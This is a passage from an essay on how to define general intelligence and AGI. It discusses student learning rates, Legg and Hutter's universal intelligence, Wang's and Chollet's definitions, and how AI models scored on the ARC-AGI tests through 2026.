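Here p is the chance that a student gets the next problem right, and n is the number of times the student has practised that skill. The starting level depends on the student (s) and the skill (k). The learning rate also depends on the student (r) and the skill (g). If some students learn much faster than others, the values of r should vary widely.

After lectures and reading but before practice, students got about 65 per cent of problems right, with the lower half averaging about 55 per cent and the upper half about 75. Each practice opportunity then raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points, for nearly everyone. At that rate, a student who starts at 55 per cent needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80 per cent, while a student who starts at 75 needs about three. A teacher who saw only how many problems each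 student needed would probably call the second a fast learner.

In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in another large and varied sample of students. The result suits their employer, Carnegie Learning, which sells educational software, but it agrees with the original study.

The best objection, which Skycak makes in *Critique of Paper*, is that the method ignores whatever students learn from the initial instruction, before practice starts. Suppose two students would each get 50 per cent of the problems right before a lecture, and after attending it one gets 75 per cent right and the other 55. The first has learned five times as much from the lecture, but the model treats this as a higher starting level and may give them identical learning rates. Skycak also argues that the measured rates were less alike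 than the word "astonishing" suggests. The study is therefore good evidence that people improve at similar rates when software gives them well-chosen problems and immediate feedback, but weaker evidence that they learn equally well from a lecture or without a teacher.

Even if everyone learned at the same rate, learning could still be essential to intelligence. If every car in a race has the same engine, the engine doesn't explain any of the difference in lap times, but the cars still need it to move. Woodrow and Koedinger studied differences between people, all of whom can learn. A definition of AGI has to separate people from things that can't do what people do, so a better comparison is with other species or machines.

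### The power to learn new domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who founded the online forum LessWrong, describes AGI in the forum's entry *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) as having some form of the general intelligence that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also drive cars and do algebra, although their ancestors faced no similar problems and evolution has not had time to adapt them to either. An AGI would likewise be able to learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". This view of human generality is common on LessWrong.

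Yudkowsky's definition is close to Woodrow's, but applied to a species instead of a person, and it requires no particular level of performance. A machine that could learn any new subject but never became more than mediocre at it would arguably qualify, while the bundle of ten thousand frozen programs would not, however good each program was. Yudkowsky doesn't require perfect generality either, since people find it much easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler.

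The comparison with chimpanzees is imperfect because people inherit a culture as well as a brain. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, note that most people would struggle to find food or build a shelter without knowledge and technology that others have accumulated. Similarly, almost everyone who understands special relativity learned it from a teacher or a book rather than working it out themselves. "Learning a new domain" can therefore mean discovering it or learning it from people who already know it. The second is a much less demanding standard for a machine, and it is the one that most people meet.

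Humans are general because they learn, but Yudkowsky's description also leaves open whether another creature could be general with an enormous stock of instincts instead. Legg and Hutter's definition helps to explain when those instincts would not be enough.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of AI, noticed that many definitions of intelligence mention learning, adaptation or experience. They inferred that the environment must contain things the individual doesn't know in advance, since there would otherwise be nothing to adapt to. Their own definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and observes the results. As a formula, the definition is

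Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

and the symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule. Given everything the agent has done, observed and received so far, the rule specifies the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. Given the same history, it specifies the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
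- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- Σ means adding up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The goal is always to collect reward, but this still allows many kinds of task. An environment can give a reward for winning at chess, solving a puzzle or anything else that a program can check, much as a trainer gives a dog a treat for a trick.

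The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with each extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58. The weighting gives higher scores to agents that expect the simple pattern.

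Some critics dislike this feature. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The score therefore reflects a narrower range of environments than the "wide range" in the definition.

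The formula has no separate term for learning, but an agent still has to learn because the same agent faces every environment in the sum without being told which one it is in. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, the learner takes the action that has brought the best reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue gets an excellent result in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because it is complex. Elsewhere, Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns that the crude learner would exploit, so the crude learner gets the higher score. An agent that also remembers the previous step does better still because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward.

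### Ten rounds and two buttons

A small example shows how much an agent can gain by learning. An agent plays ten rounds, pressing button A or button B in each. In one environment, A gives one point every time and B gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The environments are equally likely.

| Policy | Points if A pays | Points if B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
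| Start with A and switch after one failure | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Start with A and switch after three failures | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Know in advance which button pays | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The policy that always presses A is perfect in one environment and useless in the other. The policy that switches after one failure loses at most one point, and no policy without advance information can do better on average, because the first press is a guess. The slower learner averages one point less, so the score also reflects learning efficiency. Legg and Hutter observe that their measure likewise gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from their data, although it doesn't account for how much computing power they use.

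The agent with advance information gets the highest score and learns nothing. The need for learning therefore comes from what the agent doesn't know, rather than from the game itself. If p is the probability that A pays, the fixed policy averages 10p points and the policy that switches after one failure averages 9 + p. The difference between them is

(9 + p) − 10p = 9 × (1 − p)

When p is one half, learning is worth 4.5 points. When p is 99 per cent, it is worth 0.09, and when the agent's designer is certain that A gives the points, it is worth nothing. This explains why a factory robot that always handles the same part can work perfectly without learning, and why an animal can rely on instinct in a place that never changes. But a large stock of instincts fails when the creature meets something that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for.

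The example also shows that a good learner needn't contain anything that looks like a learning mechanism. A programmer could write a table of what to press after every possible sequence of payments and failures. It would need 1,023 entries for ten rounds and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. The table would never change, but the agent's choices would still depend on its experience. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar imaginary machine, a huge table of questions and answers, to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments.

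Universal intelligence is more useful for explaining why generality requires learning than for deciding whether a machine is an AGI. No program can compute K exactly, so testers could only estimate a score from a sample of environments. The definition also has no threshold for "general", and human performance isn't an obvious choice. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

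### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A world that takes 50 bits to describe on one reference machine might take 10 on another, which multiplies its weight by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was reasonably simple.

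When predicting a sequence of symbols, the choice of machine matters fairly little, because changing it adds only a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this limit does not hold for agents. An agent's actions determine what it gets to see, so a bad initial assumption can stop the agent from ever finding the evidence that would correct that assumption.

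Their proof uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible universal intelligence score, provided that it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter choose a different machine for AIXI, on which a peculiar environment has a very short description. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on. AIXI therefore gives this environment a high initial probability. Nothing that happens while AIXI follows the policy can lower that probability, because the environment looks exactly like a normal one until the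 agent departs from the policy. As a result, AIXI sticks to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it.

Scores on the measure itself also depend on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy gets almost the highest possible score. There are also machines on which AIXI scores close to zero.

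Adding a third environment to the two-button example shows how the weights can affect the value of learning. In this environment, every press earns a point if the first press was B, and no press does if the first was A. It has a weight of 0.98, and the original two have 0.01 each. The policy that starts with A and switches after a failure now averages 0.19 points, while always pressing B averages 9.9. A policy that starts with B and switches after a failure would average 9.99. Learning adds only 0.09 points to always pressing B because these weights make the score depend almost entirely on the first press.

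Such weights look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but no stable ranking exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but somebody would have to choose the standard machine.

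The objection shows that universal intelligence cannot be an objective number, but it does much less to weaken the argument for including learning. A fixed policy can rival a learner only when most of the weight is on environments that suit that policy, which amounts to assuming that the designer knew roughly what the agent would face. People still have to choose what counts as a wide range of environments, as they did for the DeepMind levels.

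Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, draws the more radical conclusion that intelligence can't be a property of software alone, because what a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the surroundings that determine whether it has succeeded. He prefers to start from Pei Wang's definition.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

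Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't know everything relevant to its problems and the future may differ from the past. Resources are insufficient when the system has limited memory and processing power, must accept new problems at any time, and must often answer before considering everything it knows.

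Wang's definition of intelligence includes learning, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula treats learning only as a means to reward. The agent that knew in advance which button would give the reward earned the most points, but Wang would not consider its behavior intelligent, because it had nothing to adapt to. His definition also excludes AIXI, because AIXI has unlimited computing power.

Limited resources give an agent a second reason to learn, which the two-button game doesn't capture. The agent may need to learn even in a world it could fully describe. A chess player, for example, knows all the rules and could work out the best move from them if she had unlimited time. Because her time is limited, she has to learn from experience which positions tend to win.

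Legg and Hutter consider mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence either superfluous or wrong. It is superfluous if every real system has limits anyway, and wrong if a new kind of computer could remove them, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence relative to brain size, but Wang's definition requires only that a system cope with limited resources.

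Neither side can be shown to be simply right. Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Wang judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be similar to the word's ordinary meaning, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Carnap asked whether such a definition was more satisfactory than its rivals, because he thought it made little sense to call it true or false.

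Crosby and Shevlin think Wang's definition does well by these criteria but gives too little credit for succeeding at difficult tasks. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that it might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever meets uncertainty. Their example is a bee, which can find its way home using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something extremely impressive but copes badly when conditions change. They imagine a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself.

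The composer is the weaker of the two examples. He presumably learned to compose, and he has to solve new musical problems in every symphony, so he adapts very well within music but badly outside it. His narrow adaptability doesn't show that intelligence can exist without adaptation.

The Resilient Expert is harder for Wang to dismiss than the bee, whose navigation is too limited to be general. Crosby and Shevlin think one could imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Such a system would answer any question that a person could, and refusing to call it intelligent would depart a long way from ordinary usage, when closeness to ordinary usage is the first of Carnap's criteria. Wang could reply that new problems keep arising, so no finite system can know enough to match people on every question for long. That is a claim about the world rather than about the meaning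 of "intelligence", and it is only as strong as the evidence that problems the expert cannot answer will keep arising.

Bennett's version of adaptability depends more on task success. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more, and he includes how much data and energy each system needs. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it often gives no ranking. For example, the trained chess program can beat a grandmaster and the woman at the chess club can learn bridge, so neither counts as more adaptable.

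## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Wang's definition of intelligence requires adaptation but gives no way to calculate how much a system adapts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offered a formula. Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for how much a system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differed from that practice. He intended the definition to help researchers decide what to build and how to test it, and did not claim it was the only true one.

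### How a developer can buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned how, and the ability she used to learn it is useful for many other things, so her skill is good evidence of her intelligence. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine skill in two ways that don't make it any better at handling something new.

In Chollet's view, one way a developer can raise a program's score without making it more intelligent is to supply prior knowledge. An engineer can write a chatbot with a prepared answer to every question she expects, or solve the problems in an intelligence test herself and code the solutions. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician has written a proof.

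The other is to supply training data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a structure that stores items for quick lookup. In his version, the program responds to a new situation by finding the most similar one in the table and taking the action listed there. For a driving game, a developer could record the right steering for ten million positions of the car. A new position would nearly always be close to one of those, so the program would drive very well. It learns from data and generalises a little. But another ten million positions would only fill the gaps between the first ten million, and would not prepare it for a game in which the steering worked differently. How far the program can generalise depends on its rule for judging similarity, which stays the same however much data it holds.

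Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as recognising cats in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developer didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier situations, and in 2019 he knew of no machine that could do it. A fair test of broad or extreme generalisation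 has to be new to the developer as well as to the machine, because otherwise the developer may have solved the problem in advance.

### The system that learns and the program it produces

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from a skill program, which the system produces to do a particular task. People usually lump the two together as "an AI". For the chess company, the intelligent system is the training algorithm together with the network it adjusts, and the skill program is the frozen network that customers buy.

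At each step of training, the intelligent system generates a skill program, the task presents a situation (say, a position in a board game), and the skill program responds. The task then returns a score and some feedback, which the intelligent system uses to update itself. When training ends, the intelligent system generates a final skill program, which responds to new situations without further help. The program's skill is its average score in this final phase.

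The program therefore has the skill, but the intelligence belongs to whatever made it. Chollet uses this distinction to explain why people stop regarding a feat as intelligent once a machine can do it: the feat showed the intelligence of the researchers who built the machine.

A frozen language model can count either as the product of a training run or as an intelligent system itself, since it can work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle during a conversation and then apply it. Chollet's tests, described below, treat the model as the intelligent system.

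### The formula

For a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

and the symbols mean the following:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching that level.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and p(C) is its probability.
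- Σ adds up the results for all curricula that bring the system to the required level, so a system that only sometimes learns the task gets a lower score.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty of the task.
- P is the system's priors, and E is its experience.

The evaluator chooses which tasks to average over. Unlike Legg and Hutter, who include every environment a computer could simulate, Chollet thinks the tasks should be ones that matter to people. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but surprisingly bad at finding a long route through the same points.

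Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to the required level. If S is 1,000 bits long, then H(S) is 1,000. H(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when x is already available.

P = (H(S) − H(S | B)) ÷ H(S)

B is the system before training. If having B saves 100 bits, P is 0.1. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward P, so knowing a lot of history barely lowers a system's score when the task is chess.

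E = Σ [ H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data) ] ÷ H(S)

Chollet measures a system's experience by adding up the relevant information at each step of training that the system didn't already have. Suppose a fast learner and a slow learner both train for 100 steps, but the fast one has learned everything after ten. Chollet counts only ten steps as experience for the fast learner, because the other 90 contained nothing new to it, and all 100 for the slow one.

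GD = H(S | R and B) ÷ H(S)

R is the shortest program that would have responded perfectly during training. If S is 1,000 bits long and producing it from R and B would take another 500 bits, the generalisation difficulty (GD) is 0.5. Chollet describes GD as the fraction of S that R and B explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. Only the formula fits his claim that a task has no generalisation difficulty when R already solves it.

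One of his examples shows why R can fail. A learner sees that the number −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero". The next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, since it is 0.25 away from the true number and 0.65 away from the false one. The longer program succeeds because it keeps information that wasn't needed in training.

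### A simplified case

If there is one task, one curriculum that always works, and ω and θ both equal 1, the formula reduces to GD ÷ (P + E). The numbers below are invented, and all three systems end up equally skilled.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5 |
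| Prepared system | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29 |

The quick learner and the slow one would score the same on a test of final skill, but the formula gives the slow one half the quick one's score because it needed more than twice as much experience.

The prepared system's developer had already trained it on many similar tasks. It needs only a quarter of the quick learner's experience, so an observer who saw only the training on this task would think it the best learner of the three. It scores lowest because that earlier training both raised its priors and lowered the generalisation difficulty. A system that starts with a complete solution has a generalisation difficulty of zero and scores zero, so the bundle of ten thousand frozen programs would score zero on every task it covers.

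### What the ARC-AGI tests require

Chollet's paper came with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line so that it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second one exactly. No two tasks use the same rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private.

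So that people and machines can be compared fairly, the tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire soon after. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The tasks therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats.

Later versions came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three.

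| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Pairs of coloured grids | Pairs of coloured grids | Simple games without instructions |
| What the test-taker must work out | One rule | Several rules that interact or apply in sequence | The controls, the rules and the goal |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, and at most about 20 |
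| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Number of actions compared with people's |

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is the closest to Chollet's definition. In 2019 he listed the original's pass-or-fail scoring among its weaknesses, and suggested letting test-takers ask for more examples and counting how much feedback they needed. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

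If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the person, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first four can score at most 67 per cent.

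*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is reasonable in that each action is a piece of experience, but the score leaves out priors and generalisation difficulty, so it measures only one part of Chollet's formula.

### The rise in scores to late 2026

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 winner scored 53.5 per cent by adjusting a model's weights on the few examples in each task. OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and limited computing power, and its winner scored 24 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version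 and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent in under six months.

| Date | Model | Standard harness (%) | With the provider's own memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
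| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The score for Opus 4.6 has been revised to 0.5 per cent from the 0.25 per cent that The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch. ARC Prize then compared models with the second-best of ten players, but now uses roughly the median of those who finish a level.

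Most of the dispute about these scores concerns the harness, the software that sends the model each screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when the company turned on two features of its own system, one that preserves this reasoning and one that summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off.

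Chollet accepted the principle. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings "that are available to all API users", meaning developers who pay to use the model. ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports 62.7 per cent for Astra under the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent under the adapter. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both figures at the end of October.

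News reports, including early coverage by The Next Web, which later published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. These scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparisons are Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8 or, roughly, Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 38.3. Astra is a large improvement either way.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness at the highest effort. The 37 points it missed under the Standard harness therefore probably reflect limits on what it could retain between moves more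 than an inability to work out the games.

Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2 per cent) than to "low" (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness preserves.

### Astra's actions compared with people's

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using actions less efficiently than people even after it could finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

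The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds because it excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and for many games six or more did. Astra therefore did better than a typical successful player, and presumably much better than a typical player.

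But only moves in the game count as actions. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and the score is the same as if it had chosen at once. Astra's notes show that it described the games in a kind of algebra, compactly recording where the objects were and which actions should come next. This is an impressive way to learn from little experience, but it takes fewer actions partly because it uses more computation.

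### Priors, practice, cost and memory

Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes, which would exclude Astra from the comparison. The tests assume Core Knowledge, which is roughly what an infant has, while a frontier model has trained on a vast amount of text and code, some of it presumably about games and puzzles. The human players weren't infants either, and many must have played video games before. The tests control for priors by leaving out language and facts, but they don't measure a test-taker's priors.

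Training on similar puzzles is the more serious problem, because it can turn a slow learner into a prepared system like the one in the simplified case. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions, repeating the process millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's files use those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

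With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made it harder to prepare by practising on imitation games. It keeps 110 of the 135 games private, and the private games differ from the public ones in both rules and layout. It also treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. A model that has practised this way should therefore still have something to work out in each private game.

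Practice could still help a model learn how to explore, what kinds of rules to expect and how to keep notes. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger reasoning, but The Decoder pointed to a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 could state the hidden rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

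Astra came out about six months after the format became public, so the same question applies to it. Its low action count could come from a quick learner or from a prepared system, and those two had very different scores in the simplified case. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly argues that comparing people's actions with a model's describes how efficiently each behaves but does not establish what ability lies behind the behaviour. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from little play, but much weaker evidence about how much preparation made that possible.

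ARC Prize reports the cost of computing beside each score, but this cost doesn't affect the score. Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they finished, including a $5 bonus, so people would have done much better than Astra on a measure based on cost. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing, although he wrote that someone might reasonably want to measure efficiency in computing, time, energy or risk.

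The test also doesn't require a system to retain anything from one game to the next. A player has to remember the first level to solve the fifth, but can forget the game once it ends. A system with the kind of amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 could get a perfect score. The formula also leaves out retention between tasks, because Chollet assumed for simplicity that a system returns to its initial state before each new one. He thought researchers could readily extend the formula to lifelong learning. The extension would need some care, because whatever a system kept from one task would count as priors on the next, and higher priors lower the score.

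### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that saturation would not prove AGI. The test's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Many things people learn to do, such as running a business or bringing up a child, are not like this.

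ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Because this covers every skill a human can acquire, failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing one. When the best models scored below 1 per cent on games that ordinary people could finish, they evidently weren't AGI by this definition. A model that passes has acquired the skills for 55 small games, which is compatible with being AGI but far from enough to establish it.

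ARC Prize builds a harder test whenever models master the last one. This might look like moving the goalposts, but the foundation is open about it. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. In September it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. A series like this can show that a gap remains, but not that it has closed. Deciding whether a system is AGI would require fixing in advance what range of skills is enough, as with the DeepMind levels.

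### Whether the tests measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle

All three versions of ARC use small coloured grids, rules that a person can discover quickly and answers that a computer can check. Success might therefore show an aptitude for this kind of puzzle rather than a general ability to learn. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything else. He said his hopes for the test might prove as mistaken as the 1970s hope that progress at chess would produce broad mental abilities.

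The evidence since then is mixed. In the test's favour, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when the first reasoning models appeared, and those models were also much better at programming. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 although, according to OpenAI, it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The harness accounts for part of that low score, but even 38.3 per cent is poor for games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. If the score measured a single general ability to handle new problems, it should have predicted Sol's mathematical ability better. Sol's success in mathematics might instead reflect how much mathematics it was trained on, as Chollet would expect. In that case, the test could still be a good measure of learning, but it would not be a good guide to what a model can do.

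Varying the tasks would be better. Chollet suggested training a system on one game, measuring how much practice it needs to master variants that its developer has never seen, and repeating this for many games. A strong human player of Dota 2, for example, can play well with a new character on the first attempt. The same method would work for bookkeeping or law, with unfamiliar rules instead of an unfamiliar game.

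### Whether intelligence reduces to this efficiency

The computer scientist Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. He says the definition may leave out creativity. People also call someone intelligent for using what she already knows. An experienced doctor may quickly identify a rare disease without learning anything new, but the formula would give almost no credit to a machine that did the same after starting out with all her knowledge. Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Expert, already a problem for Wang's definition, would score close to zero.

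Gurevich is also unconvinced by the mathematics. As with universal intelligence, the result depends on the choice of programming language, which can change a ratio enormously. Suppose that in one language the two lengths in the formula for generalisation difficulty are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In another language, both might be a million bits longer, and the difficulty would be 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1. Even if researchers agreed on one language, no program could compute these lengths, or even estimate them to within a fixed margin of error. Gurevich therefore thinks the formula can serve as inspiration but not as the foundation of Chollet's approach. In practice it already serves only as inspiration, since Chollet acknowledged that ARC does not quantify generalisation difficulty.

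The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. One answer is how much instruction and practice a system needs to learn a new skill. An employer would want to know this about a new clerk. Aguilera Briones points out that it differs from what the DeepMind levels and the ten-ability profile measure. It is worth measuring even if "intelligence" is too broad a name for it.

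## What counts as learning in a trained AI model

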